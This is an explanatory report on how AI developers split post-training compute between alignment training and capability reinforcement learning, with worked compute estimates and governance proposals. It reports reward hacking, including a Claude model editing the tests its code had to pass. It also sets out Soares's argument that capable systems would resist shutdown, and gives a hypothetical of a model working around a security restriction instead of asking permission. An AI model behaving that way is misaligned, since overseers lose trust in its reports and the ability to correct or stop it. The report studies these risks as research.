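# How much post-training compute goes to safety and how much to capability reinforcement learning

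## The stages of training and the argument from unequal spending

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek build these models in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches the network language and knowledge of the world. The later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers questions, writes software and declines some requests. Every stage uses computing power, or compute, which developers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of running an AI chip (GPU-hours).

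Developers use post-training to make a model more capable and to make it behave well, which means being honest, refusing to help with serious harm and respecting limits on its actions. Since late 2024 they have put much more compute into capability, mainly through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and computer tasks. They have said little about how much they spend on good behaviour, and no developer of the most advanced models appears to have published how it divided compute between the two in a final training run. The division matters because some researchers expect a model to keep its skills in unfamiliar situations where its good behaviour fails, and unequal spending seems to support that view.

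### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, the model reads a passage and predicts the next token. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything and the collection can be enormous. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, a figure that *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses in its cost estimates. Anthropic's system card (2026) for a current model, Claude Opus 5, lists its training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated.

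A pretrained model continues documents, which differs from answering people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) includes an example in which GPT-3 received a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog. It replied with more story assignments, presumably because such requests often appear in lists.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model still trains by predicting the next token, but the data are now prompts paired with good responses for it to imitate. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the early recipe used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Later recipes use around a million, mostly written by models. Developers often make these by having a model attempt each problem several times and keeping only the correct attempts.

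Fine-tuning can serve any purpose. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes fine-tuning that covers reasoning, chat, safety and agent tasks together. In agent tasks, a model acts through tools over many steps. Before fine-tuning, NVIDIA adds a "mid-training" stage with 65.4 billion tokens of code repositories, bug reports matched to their fixes, and records of agents at work. This stage is also capability training, though it involves no reinforcement learning.

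### Preference, safety and character training

In preference training, a person or another model judges which of several answers is better, so nobody has to write a good answer for the model to imitate. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements and express them as a number. Then, in reinforcement learning, the main model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. One complete attempt at a task is called an episode, or rollout.

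In the standard version that Lambert sets out, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the model can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

Preference training is meant to improve helpfulness, tone and instruction following. It does not by itself make a model safe. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model, InstructGPT, usually did what the user asked even when that could cause harm, and that when asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did.

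Safety training therefore uses its own data, which consists of prompts on dangerous or sensitive subjects and a written policy on what an acceptable answer may contain. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. In the fine-tuning step, OpenAI attaches the policy to each prompt and has a reasoning model use it to work out an answer. A judge model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the new model on the remaining data, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

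In the reinforcement learning step, two reward models score each final answer between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but forbids operational detail. The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. With invented scores, a step-by-step guide might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A one-line refusal is perfectly safe but not very helpful, so its reward might be 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. An overview with advice on protecting a car might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a serious violation, and a curt refusal also gets a low reward.

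The Chinese developer DeepSeek used a simpler method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company assembled 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and trained a reward model to tell the two apart. This model scores both the reasoning and the final answer, while OpenAI's scores only the final answer.

Character training aims to give a model stable values and dispositions, a broader goal than preventing a list of forbidden outputs, and often starts from a written document. Anthropic describes the post-training of Opus 5 as a whole as aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", which the company publishes. That post-training also includes a great deal of reinforcement learning on puzzles, software and other tasks, so it is hard to separate alignment spending from other spending. Below, "alignment training" means safety and character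 training, and includes preference training only where stated.

### Capability reinforcement learning

Capability reinforcement learning (capability RL) uses the same loop of attempt, score and update, but the score comes from checking the result. The training data are problems that allow such checks, such as mathematics problems with reference answers and programming problems with tests that the code must pass. Developers call rewards based on these checks verifiable.

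DeepSeek-AI gives the details for mathematics. The model reasons at whatever length it likes, up to a cap, and puts its final answer in a set format. A program compares that answer with the reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A separate reward covers the format. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the procedure rates each attempt against the other 15:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

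If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and all of them follow the format, the average accuracy reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts, including the reasoning, and lowers it in the others, without anyone telling the model how to reason. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

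Comparing an attempt with the reference answer takes almost no compute. Most of the compute goes to generating the attempts, which in DeepSeek's run could reach 32,768 tokens each and later 65,536. Agent tasks take even longer. In the pipeline of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an earlier NVIDIA model, software engineering has its own reinforcement learning stage because its episodes are so slow that they would delay everything else.

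This kind of training can run for so long partly because a check against a known number is much harder to cheat than a reward model. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model under training tends to exploit its weak spots, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek kept reward models out of its reasoning tasks for that reason, and found that longer training against preference rewards also risked reward hacking. Relying on automatic checks limits what can be trained, however. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was difficult to determine automatically.

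### How the balance shifted

Before late 2024, post-training was mostly preference and safety work, and it used little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and its reinforcement learning took 60, or 0.13% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) They also report that the feedback training made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. They called the compute used for this training "the cost of increasing model alignment", although much of what the training rewarded was simply usefulness to customers.

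These proportions held for some time. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to a 2025 essay by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. As late as November 2024, the open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, according to Lambert's summary.

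By then OpenAI had announced o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), published on 12 September, reported that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Epoch AI guesses that o1's reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. So a relatively small amount of compute had produced a very large gain, and OpenAI's charts showed accuracy still rising each time compute was multiplied. This gave developers a reason to scale up capability RL as they had once scaled up pretraining.

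In the same release, OpenAI also taught the preview version of o1 the company's safety rules and how to reason about them. The model answered safely on 93% of a difficult set of harmful prompts, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no compute figure for this training.

DeepSeek published a full post-training recipe in January 2025. It starts with fine-tuning on a small dataset, followed by a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model is then fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and a final mixed stage adds rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek reports using about 80,000 reinforcement learning prompts in mathematics, code, science and logic, 66,000 for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. Prompt counts are a poor guide to compute, since one prompt may require a paragraph and another thirty pages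 of reasoning.

Training recipes changed again in 2026, and several developers now train separate specialist models and merge them into one. The final model generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the relevant specialist would have given each token. NVIDIA trains and merges specialists for video reasoning, visual tool use and alignment this way.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. Post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55% of the total between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections. These are shares of all the compute the two companies run, not of any one model's training, and the estimate puts capability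 and alignment in the same category.

### The gap thesis

The idea that a model's skill outpaces its good behaviour is older than this shift. Nate Soares wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that "capabilities generalize better than alignment", meaning that a model's capabilities carry over better than its alignment to situations unlike those in training. This report calls that claim the gap thesis.

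Soares expects that some AI system will eventually generalise so well that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in its most impressive feats. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment will then prove to have been shallow. The prediction draws on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, and it gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough in their surroundings. Human abilities carried over to new surroundings, but human motives no longer fitted that end as well. When people became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception and went on enjoying food.

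Soares argues that capability and alignment would diverge because many different kinds of training lead to good reasoning. A system that learns to think accurately in one field picks up lessons that apply in others, because the same simple logic underlies them. Nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the goals its developers intended, since accurate reasoning serves almost any goal. Capability may even work against alignment. Staying in operation helps with most goals, so a system that has become good at pursuing goals has a reason to resist being shut down, whatever it learned earlier about accepting shutdown. Soares adds that good answers to moral questions in testing are little evidence against this argument, because a system could give them before the turn and still fail after it.

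*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces the thesis to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky and also presents the opposing argument that alignment generalises further than capabilities.

### The argument from unequal spending

Soares's argument does not depend on how developers divide their compute. The growth of capability RL suggests another route to the same conclusion, in three premises:

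1. Developers spend far more compute on capability RL than on alignment training.
2. A model learns a trait more robustly when its developer spends more compute on training that trait.
3. What a model has learned more robustly holds up better in new situations, so its capabilities will hold up where its alignment fails.

The first premise can be checked by adding up compute, once one has settled which compute counts as alignment training. The other two are claims about how neural networks learn, which experiments can help test. To see how the premises fit together, suppose a model has completed millions of coding episodes and far fewer in which the right move was to stop and ask permission. Its owner then deploys it in an unfamiliar computer system, where a security restriction prevents it from finishing a task. If the argument is right, the model will probably still be good at finding a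 way around the restriction but fail to stop and ask permission.

The two arguments for the gap thesis imply different remedies. If unequal spending causes the gap, a developer can narrow it by moving compute from capability RL to alignment training. If Soares is right about the cause, more training of the present kind would not close the gap, because the gap comes from limits on what that training can achieve.

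## What counts as safety compute, and how to calculate a share

The safety share is the compute used for alignment training divided by some total. The premise that developers use far more compute for capability RL than for alignment training is a claim about this share. Reasonable people can choose different totals, measure in different units and disagree about which training counts as alignment. Any of these choices can change the share tenfold for the same model.

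### Four possible totals

Post-training compute is the natural total for comparing alignment training with capability RL, since most of both happens in post-training. Adding pretraining gives the total for the final training run and makes both shares smaller, sometimes drastically. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, all of post-training used less than 2% of the final run's compute.

It is not always clear where a final run begins. OpenAI used other models to write and filter the safety examples for GPT-5, and a final-run total excludes that compute because it counts as data generation. Such a total also leaves out some of the compute used for capability training. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers list distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), synthetic data and reward models among the methods that can now take significant compute. When a developer trains specialist models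 and merges them, the total also depends on whether the specialists' training counts as part of the merged model's final run.

A company's total for research and development (R&D) covers much more, including experiments, failed runs, evaluations and research on models it will never release. Anthropic used this kind of total when it estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A company could raise this share by studying the internal workings of its old models, without giving its next model any more training in honesty. An R&D share therefore provides little evidence about the first premise, which concerns what a model has practised.

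The widest total is all the compute a company uses, most of which may go to answering customers. Some of that compute also protects people, because many companies run classifiers, which are small models that check conversations for misuse. Classifiers can use a lot of chips without changing the main model's weights.

Existing rules for counting compute don't settle which total to use, because they serve another purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute explains that regulators use the total as a rough proxy for a model's capability. Regulators attach safety obligations to models above a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such thresholds, three of which affect a safety share. Under these three, a developer should count all the compute a project uses, except compute behind open resources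 that already existed and compute used for activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society. A company that builds on someone else's open model, for example, would not count that model's pretraining.

Under the second rule, two companies with identical post-training could report very different shares of their training totals because one started from a free model. Because of the word "only" in the third rule, training that makes a model both safer and more useful stays in the count. That is sensible for a threshold meant to catch capable models, but when used to calculate a safety share, the rule gives only a lower bound on alignment compute.

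### Units, and the cost of reinforcement learning

Developers seldom publish the compute used in each training stage, so outsiders often use counts of prompts, episodes, tokens or training steps (single updates of the weights) instead. These counts can be very poor measures of compute. Patel and AJ (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the firm SemiAnalysis, that Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of reasoning training. But finding questions of the right difficulty took extensive filtering and repeated runs of the model, and a model may make anywhere from a few to several hundred attempts at each question. Patel and AJ conclude that reinforcement learning can be efficient with data but very inefficient with compute.

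A simple formula shows how prompts turn into compute. To process one token, a chip multiplies each weight the model is using by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, so generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters. (Parameters here are the weights. Many current models use only a fraction of theirs for any one token, and only that fraction counts.)

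Training on the same token costs about three times as much. The model processes the token again, for another 2N. The procedure then works backwards through the network and calculates two things at each layer: how the result depends on the layer's inputs, and how it depends on the layer's weights. Each calculation takes about 2N, which brings the cost of training to 6N. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, the total is

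C ≈ (2N + 6N) × prompts × samples × tokens per episode = 8 × N × prompts × samples × tokens per episode,

where "samples" is the number of attempts at each prompt.

A hypothetical model has 50 billion active parameters. Its developer trains it on 100,000 safety prompts, with 500-token answers, and 100,000 coding tasks, with 50,000-token episodes. The model makes 8 attempts at each prompt and each task.

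- Safety: 100,000 × 8 × 500 = 400 million tokens, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- Coding: 100,000 × 8 × 50,000 = 40 billion tokens, or 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

Safety accounts for half of the prompts and half of the episodes, but only 1% of the tokens and 1% of the compute. Model size doesn't affect these shares, because N appears on both sides and cancels. Safety's share of training steps depends on how the developer batches the episodes. If each step has a fixed number of episodes, about half of the episodes in every step concern safety. If each step has a fixed number of tokens and the developer trains on the two batches separately, safety gets 1% of the steps.

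Compute isn't the right unit for every question. Episodes would be a better unit if a model learned about as much from a short episode as from a long one. But the argument from unequal spending is about compute, and an outsider who saw only the prompt counts in this example would conclude there was no imbalance.

Safety's share also depends on the training method. Suppose the developer used the same 100,000 safety prompts for supervised fine-tuning, with one ready-made answer each and one pass through the data. The model would generate nothing and would train on 50 million tokens at 6N each. That would take less than a tenth of the compute that the reinforcement learning version uses, and safety's share would fall to about 0.09%.

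The formula leaves out a good deal, but some of the omissions hardly affect a share because they raise the compute for safety and coding alike. For example, if the developer penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, a copy of the starting model also has to process every token, which adds about 2N. Training on each episode a second time adds another 6N.

Other omissions affect one side more than the other. The largest for coding is attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back over earlier text as it processes each new token. The formula ignores this work, which grows with the length of the text. In a standard dense model, attention increases the compute for each token by a fraction of roughly t ÷ 6d, where t is the number of earlier tokens and d is the width of the network (how many numbers represent each token). With a width of 8,192, attention adds about 50% to the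 compute for a 50,000-token episode and about 0.5% to that for a 500-token answer. Counting it lowers safety's share from 1% to about 0.7%. The correction would be smaller for many newer models, which use forms of attention that need less compute.

Grading, by contrast, raises safety's share. A program can check code using almost no chip time, but judging whether an answer is safe usually takes another language model. If a grader as large as the model itself writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each 500-token safety answer, grading uses as much compute as generation and training combined, and safety's share doubles to about 2%.

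Coding also involves work that isn't included in the chip count. An environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository with its tests or a web browser. According to Patel and AJ, most environments run on servers with ordinary processors and no AI chips, and computer-use tasks often last several hours. AI chips may sit idle while the model waits for a program to finish, which adds GPU-hours but no FLOP.

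GPU-hours and FLOP measure different things even when no chips sit waiting. A model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, but in training it can process a whole episode at once. If chips reach 10% of their top speed when generating and 40% when training, generation that accounts for a quarter of the FLOP takes 57% of the GPU-hours. Long episodes tend to raise that percentage, because a few slow attempts can hold up the rest of a batch, so safety's share of GPU-hours is probably even lower than its share of FLOP.

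### Training that serves both purposes

The running example assumes that every prompt is about either safety or coding, but real training is harder to sort. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a single reinforcement learning stage in which Anthropic's models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. The terms have also changed over time. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it called what followed pretraining the "post-training alignment process" (quoted in Lambert's history of the term "post-training"). Taken literally, that would make the alignment share of post-training 100%.

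Preference training for helpfulness is the largest of the older cases that are hard to classify. It brings a model closer to what people want, which is one meaning of alignment, but it can also make the model less honest, since people like agreement and praise. Patel and AJ attribute the notorious flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to reinforcement learning on users' preferences. Counting all preference training as alignment would credit OpenAI with alignment compute for training that made the model behave worse.

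Instruction following is just as hard to classify. Much of this training rewards details that are easy to check, such as whether the model kept a summary to 100 words as asked, and a model that ignores such requests is a poor product. But a model also needs this skill to obey an instruction not to touch a customer's live database. The same training episodes may improve both kinds of behavior, and records of GPU-hours don't show how much training on one helped the other.

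When a coding task also rewards honesty, the safety share depends on how much of the task counts as alignment training. Suppose every coding task in the running example ends with the model writing a 200-token report on its work, and the developer rewards it for admitting that a test failed. If only the report counts, the safety share rises from 1% to 1.4%. The share is 100% if the whole episode counts, as it arguably should, because the model can only learn to report honestly on work it has done.

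Penalties for cheating are similar, but the commercial motive is stronger. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests that its code was supposed to pass, which neither customers nor safety researchers want. If a tenth of the coding tasks in the running example carry a penalty for such cheating, and those tasks count in full as alignment training, then 4.4 billion of the 40.4 billion tokens go to alignment. The safety share rises to 11%, although the developer has changed very little about the training. Counting only the extra computation needed to detect the cheating would leave the share close to 1%.

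A developer can also prevent cheating by repairing the environment. In one early experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, but rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Correcting the measurement would take some thought but almost no compute. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving environments, clarifying reward signals and monitoring for problems. Such repairs may improve a model's behavior more than a large batch of safety prompts would. Because they use very little compute, a low safety share can understate a developer's effort.

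Grader models often score safety alongside other qualities. The same grader may use a single list of criteria to score an answer's accuracy, tone and compliance with a safety policy. One could split its compute between safety and other purposes by the number of criteria for each or by their weight in the reward, but neither method is clearly correct.

Finally, alignment training can begin before post-training, and a share of post-training compute would leave out that earlier work. A developer might add a written constitution, or stories about AI systems that behave well, to the pretraining or mid-training data. Training on a billion tokens of such text, at 6N per token, would take nearly twice the compute of all the safety reinforcement learning in the running example.

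### Two proposals for drawing the line

In November 2026, two groups of researchers tried to define where capability work ends. Both wanted to enable "pacing", a deliberate slowing of AI progress, by limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Such a limit needs a definition of capability work that companies can't easily evade.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) start from three requirements. Restricting the activities that meet the definition should slow AI progress substantially, and it should still do so if companies relabel their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. The authors prefer a fairly narrow definition, though they point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would satisfy all three requirements.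 The narrower definition leaves companies free to spend the remaining compute on safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. If it is too hard to apply, they would consider dropping its exemptions for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

Two of their principles affect how alignment training is counted: they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than leave capability work uncounted, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Under the first principle, alignment training that is part of building a stronger model most likely counts as capabilities, particularly if it also makes the model more useful. The second makes the question almost irrelevant for their purpose. Moving the safety prompts in the running example into the capabilities column raises the capabilities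 share from 99% to 100%, which is too small a change to matter to a regulator. But it also reduces the safety share from 1% to zero, so a definition that works well for limiting capability compute can be useless for measuring how much alignment training a model received.

The second proposal covers both how to define safety compute and how to account for it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that companies should regularly report how they use their compute, separating AI R&D from safety R&D and customer use, and that outside auditors should check the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out how a company might do this.

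The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the GPU-hours used and details that depend on the type of work. For an R&D job, it records the owner, the chip type, the time, the code and datasets, and any further jobs it started. The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on NVIDIA's H100. People and AI systems classify each job as capabilities or non-capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its hardware stood idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. An independent auditor verifies the result.

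Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. They name "training more capable AIs" as a central case. Read strictly, this definition puts all the alignment training of a stronger model under capabilities. They are looser when describing the reporting categories, where R&D with "minimal" side benefits for capability counts as non-capabilities. Training that taught only refusals might count as non-capabilities under that description, but training in honest coding probably wouldn't. They acknowledge many edge cases, and say the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use it to hide work that greatly advances capability.

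Some shares would also be hard to calculate from the log. A training job might mix safety prompts with coding tasks, much as the final stage of DeepSeek's recipe mixed different rewards. The log would presumably list that job as one entry with one figure for GPU-hours, so an auditor would need token counts for each dataset to divide that figure. Dean and Larsen also classify the generation of reinforcement learning episodes as "internal inference", along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. Adding up only the jobs labelled as training would miss that generation compute, which could be more than half of the GPU-hours in a reinforcement learning run.

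To show what a disclosure might look like, Dean and Larsen made up an example in which capabilities R&D takes 64% of a company's compute, customers 19%, safeguard classifiers 4%, non-capabilities R&D 4% and idle hardware 7%. The last 2% is customer use that feeds back into training. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements. A share depends on the total used to calculate it. In this example, non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all compute but 6% of R&D compute. Non-capabilities R&D and safeguard classifiers together make up 8% of all compute.

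Larsen and Dean's blog post of the same title includes a second invented disclosure, for a company that has slowed down. Capabilities R&D falls to 19% and non-capabilities R&D rises to 11%. The non-capabilities share of R&D rises about sixfold, from 6% to 37%, while the compute behind it less than triples. Most of the increase in share comes from the cut in capability work. A rising safety share can therefore mean more alignment work, less capability work or both, and readers need the absolute figures to tell which.

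Dean and Larsen list the misclassification of capabilities compute among the evasions that worry them most. They estimate that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% when companies are trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities R&D in their first example. With an error that large, auditors could confirm that a company had cut its capabilities work from two thirds of its compute to a fifth, but they could not reliably distinguish a small safety programme from none.

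The table applies these definitions to the running example. The row for cheating penalties assumes that a tenth of the coding tasks carry one. The last row assumes that the model was also pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What counts as alignment training | Total | Unit | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts | Safety and coding training | Prompts or episodes | 50% |
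| Safety prompts | Safety and coding training | FLOP | 1% |
| Safety prompts and coding tasks with cheating penalties | Safety and coding training | FLOP | 11% |
| Nothing, because all of the training produces a stronger model | Safety and coding training | FLOP | 0% |
| Safety prompts | Final training run, including pretraining | FLOP | 0.005% |

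## What developers have said about the scale of reinforcement learning

Frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable models, do not publish compute logs of the kind Dean and Larsen propose, but their executives and researchers have commented on how fast reinforcement learning is growing. Most of these comments are ratios. Some compare a model's reinforcement learning with its own pretraining, and others compare it with an earlier model's reinforcement learning.

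### From a small supplement to the scale of pretraining

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, that spending on the reinforcement learning stage was "small for all players" because this way of training models to reason was new. Amodei said that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough to get "huge gains", and that companies were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

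Amodei also writes in the essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, a $1 million reinforcement learning stage would have added about 3%. But the $1 million was an illustration, and Amodei did not disclose what Anthropic had spent on reinforcement learning. His remark also covers only the new kind of reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming contests and similar tasks with objective answers. Preference and safety training presumably belong to what he calls the "tiny bit of other training on top" of the models of 2020 to 2023.

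Amodei was arguing for export controls on chips, and his case was stronger if DeepSeek had caught up only because reasoning training was still cheap. But DeepSeek's published figures for R1 also suggest that this training was cheap.

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April 2025, it reported that it had increased the training compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold since o1 and that performance was still improving. OpenAI had never disclosed how much compute o1's reinforcement learning used, so the increase can't be converted into a share of training compute. o3's reinforcement learning would have used 10% as much compute as pretraining if o1's had used 1%, and as much as pretraining if o1's had used 10%. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord attributes such large jumps to a very low starting point.

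In May 2025 Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, presented a slide comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. It showed reinforcement learning as a small addition to pretraining for o1, a larger addition for o3, and far larger than pretraining for some future model. The slide was a sketch, without units or a date for the future model, so it is evidence of OpenAI's intentions but little evidence of how much compute the company uses.

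Elon Musk's company xAI claimed to have nearly reached that point already. A chart in its Grok 4 presentation on 9 July 2025 showed reinforcement learning using about ten times as much compute as it had for Grok 3, and about as much as pretraining. At face value, that makes reinforcement learning nearly half of the final training run. But the chart had no units, and the unit matters because chips run less efficiently when they generate text. Suppose xAI was comparing GPU-hours, and chips reach 10% of their top speed in generation and 40% in training, as in the earlier example. If generation again makes up a quarter of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning, equal GPU-hours would mean that reinforcement learning performed 57% as many operations as pretraining, or 36% of the run's total operations.

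The pretraining compute in that comparison was probably large. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. So even if the chart was accurate, it did not reliably show how much the extra training had improved the model.

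### Cursor's Composer models

The strongest claim about a released product comes from Cursor, which trains models for its own coding tool. According to Plushcap's summary of *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor's 2026 announcement, the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. The consultancy Digital Applied says that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model.

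The two claims also imply that Composer 1's reinforcement learning used more than 5% as much compute as the base model's pretraining. This assumes that nearly all of the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, so that 20 times Composer 1's reinforcement learning compute was more than the pretraining compute.

A small base model makes such a ratio much easier to reach. Cursor also differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in that it built later versions on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, so it could spend its own budget on further training. Only part of that training is reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes continued pretraining on a mix of data that emphasises code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

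According to Digital Applied (2026), the training company DataCamp estimates that about 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 came from Cursor's own post-training. If the estimate counts everything Cursor added to Kimi K2.5, some of the 85% may be next-token prediction. Cursor reports that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, but does not say how it will divide that total among the stages of training.

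### The pretraining losses of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that reveal more about reinforcement learning, though the figures themselves measure only pretraining. Both scientists gave pretraining loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = − average of log(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

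A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss when the loss uses the natural logarithm.

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, hoping that developers would agree on common limits. Under these limits, companies would stop at a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. Pachocki supports using loss as the measure by arguing that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that other techniques mainly harness it.

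OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, and the unreleased model that OpenAI had in November reached 0.732. If OpenAI averaged natural logarithms over tokens, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 40% with GPT-4o to about 48% with the unreleased model.

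Until that acceleration, pretraining had barely improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the older scores. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

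Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own losses. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reproduces the figures in a detailed account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and stayed there for two more versions of Sonnet. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 in April to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for a model that Anthropic had in November and used only internally.

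Kaplan compared these losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The two companies measure loss on different scales, so losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
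| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

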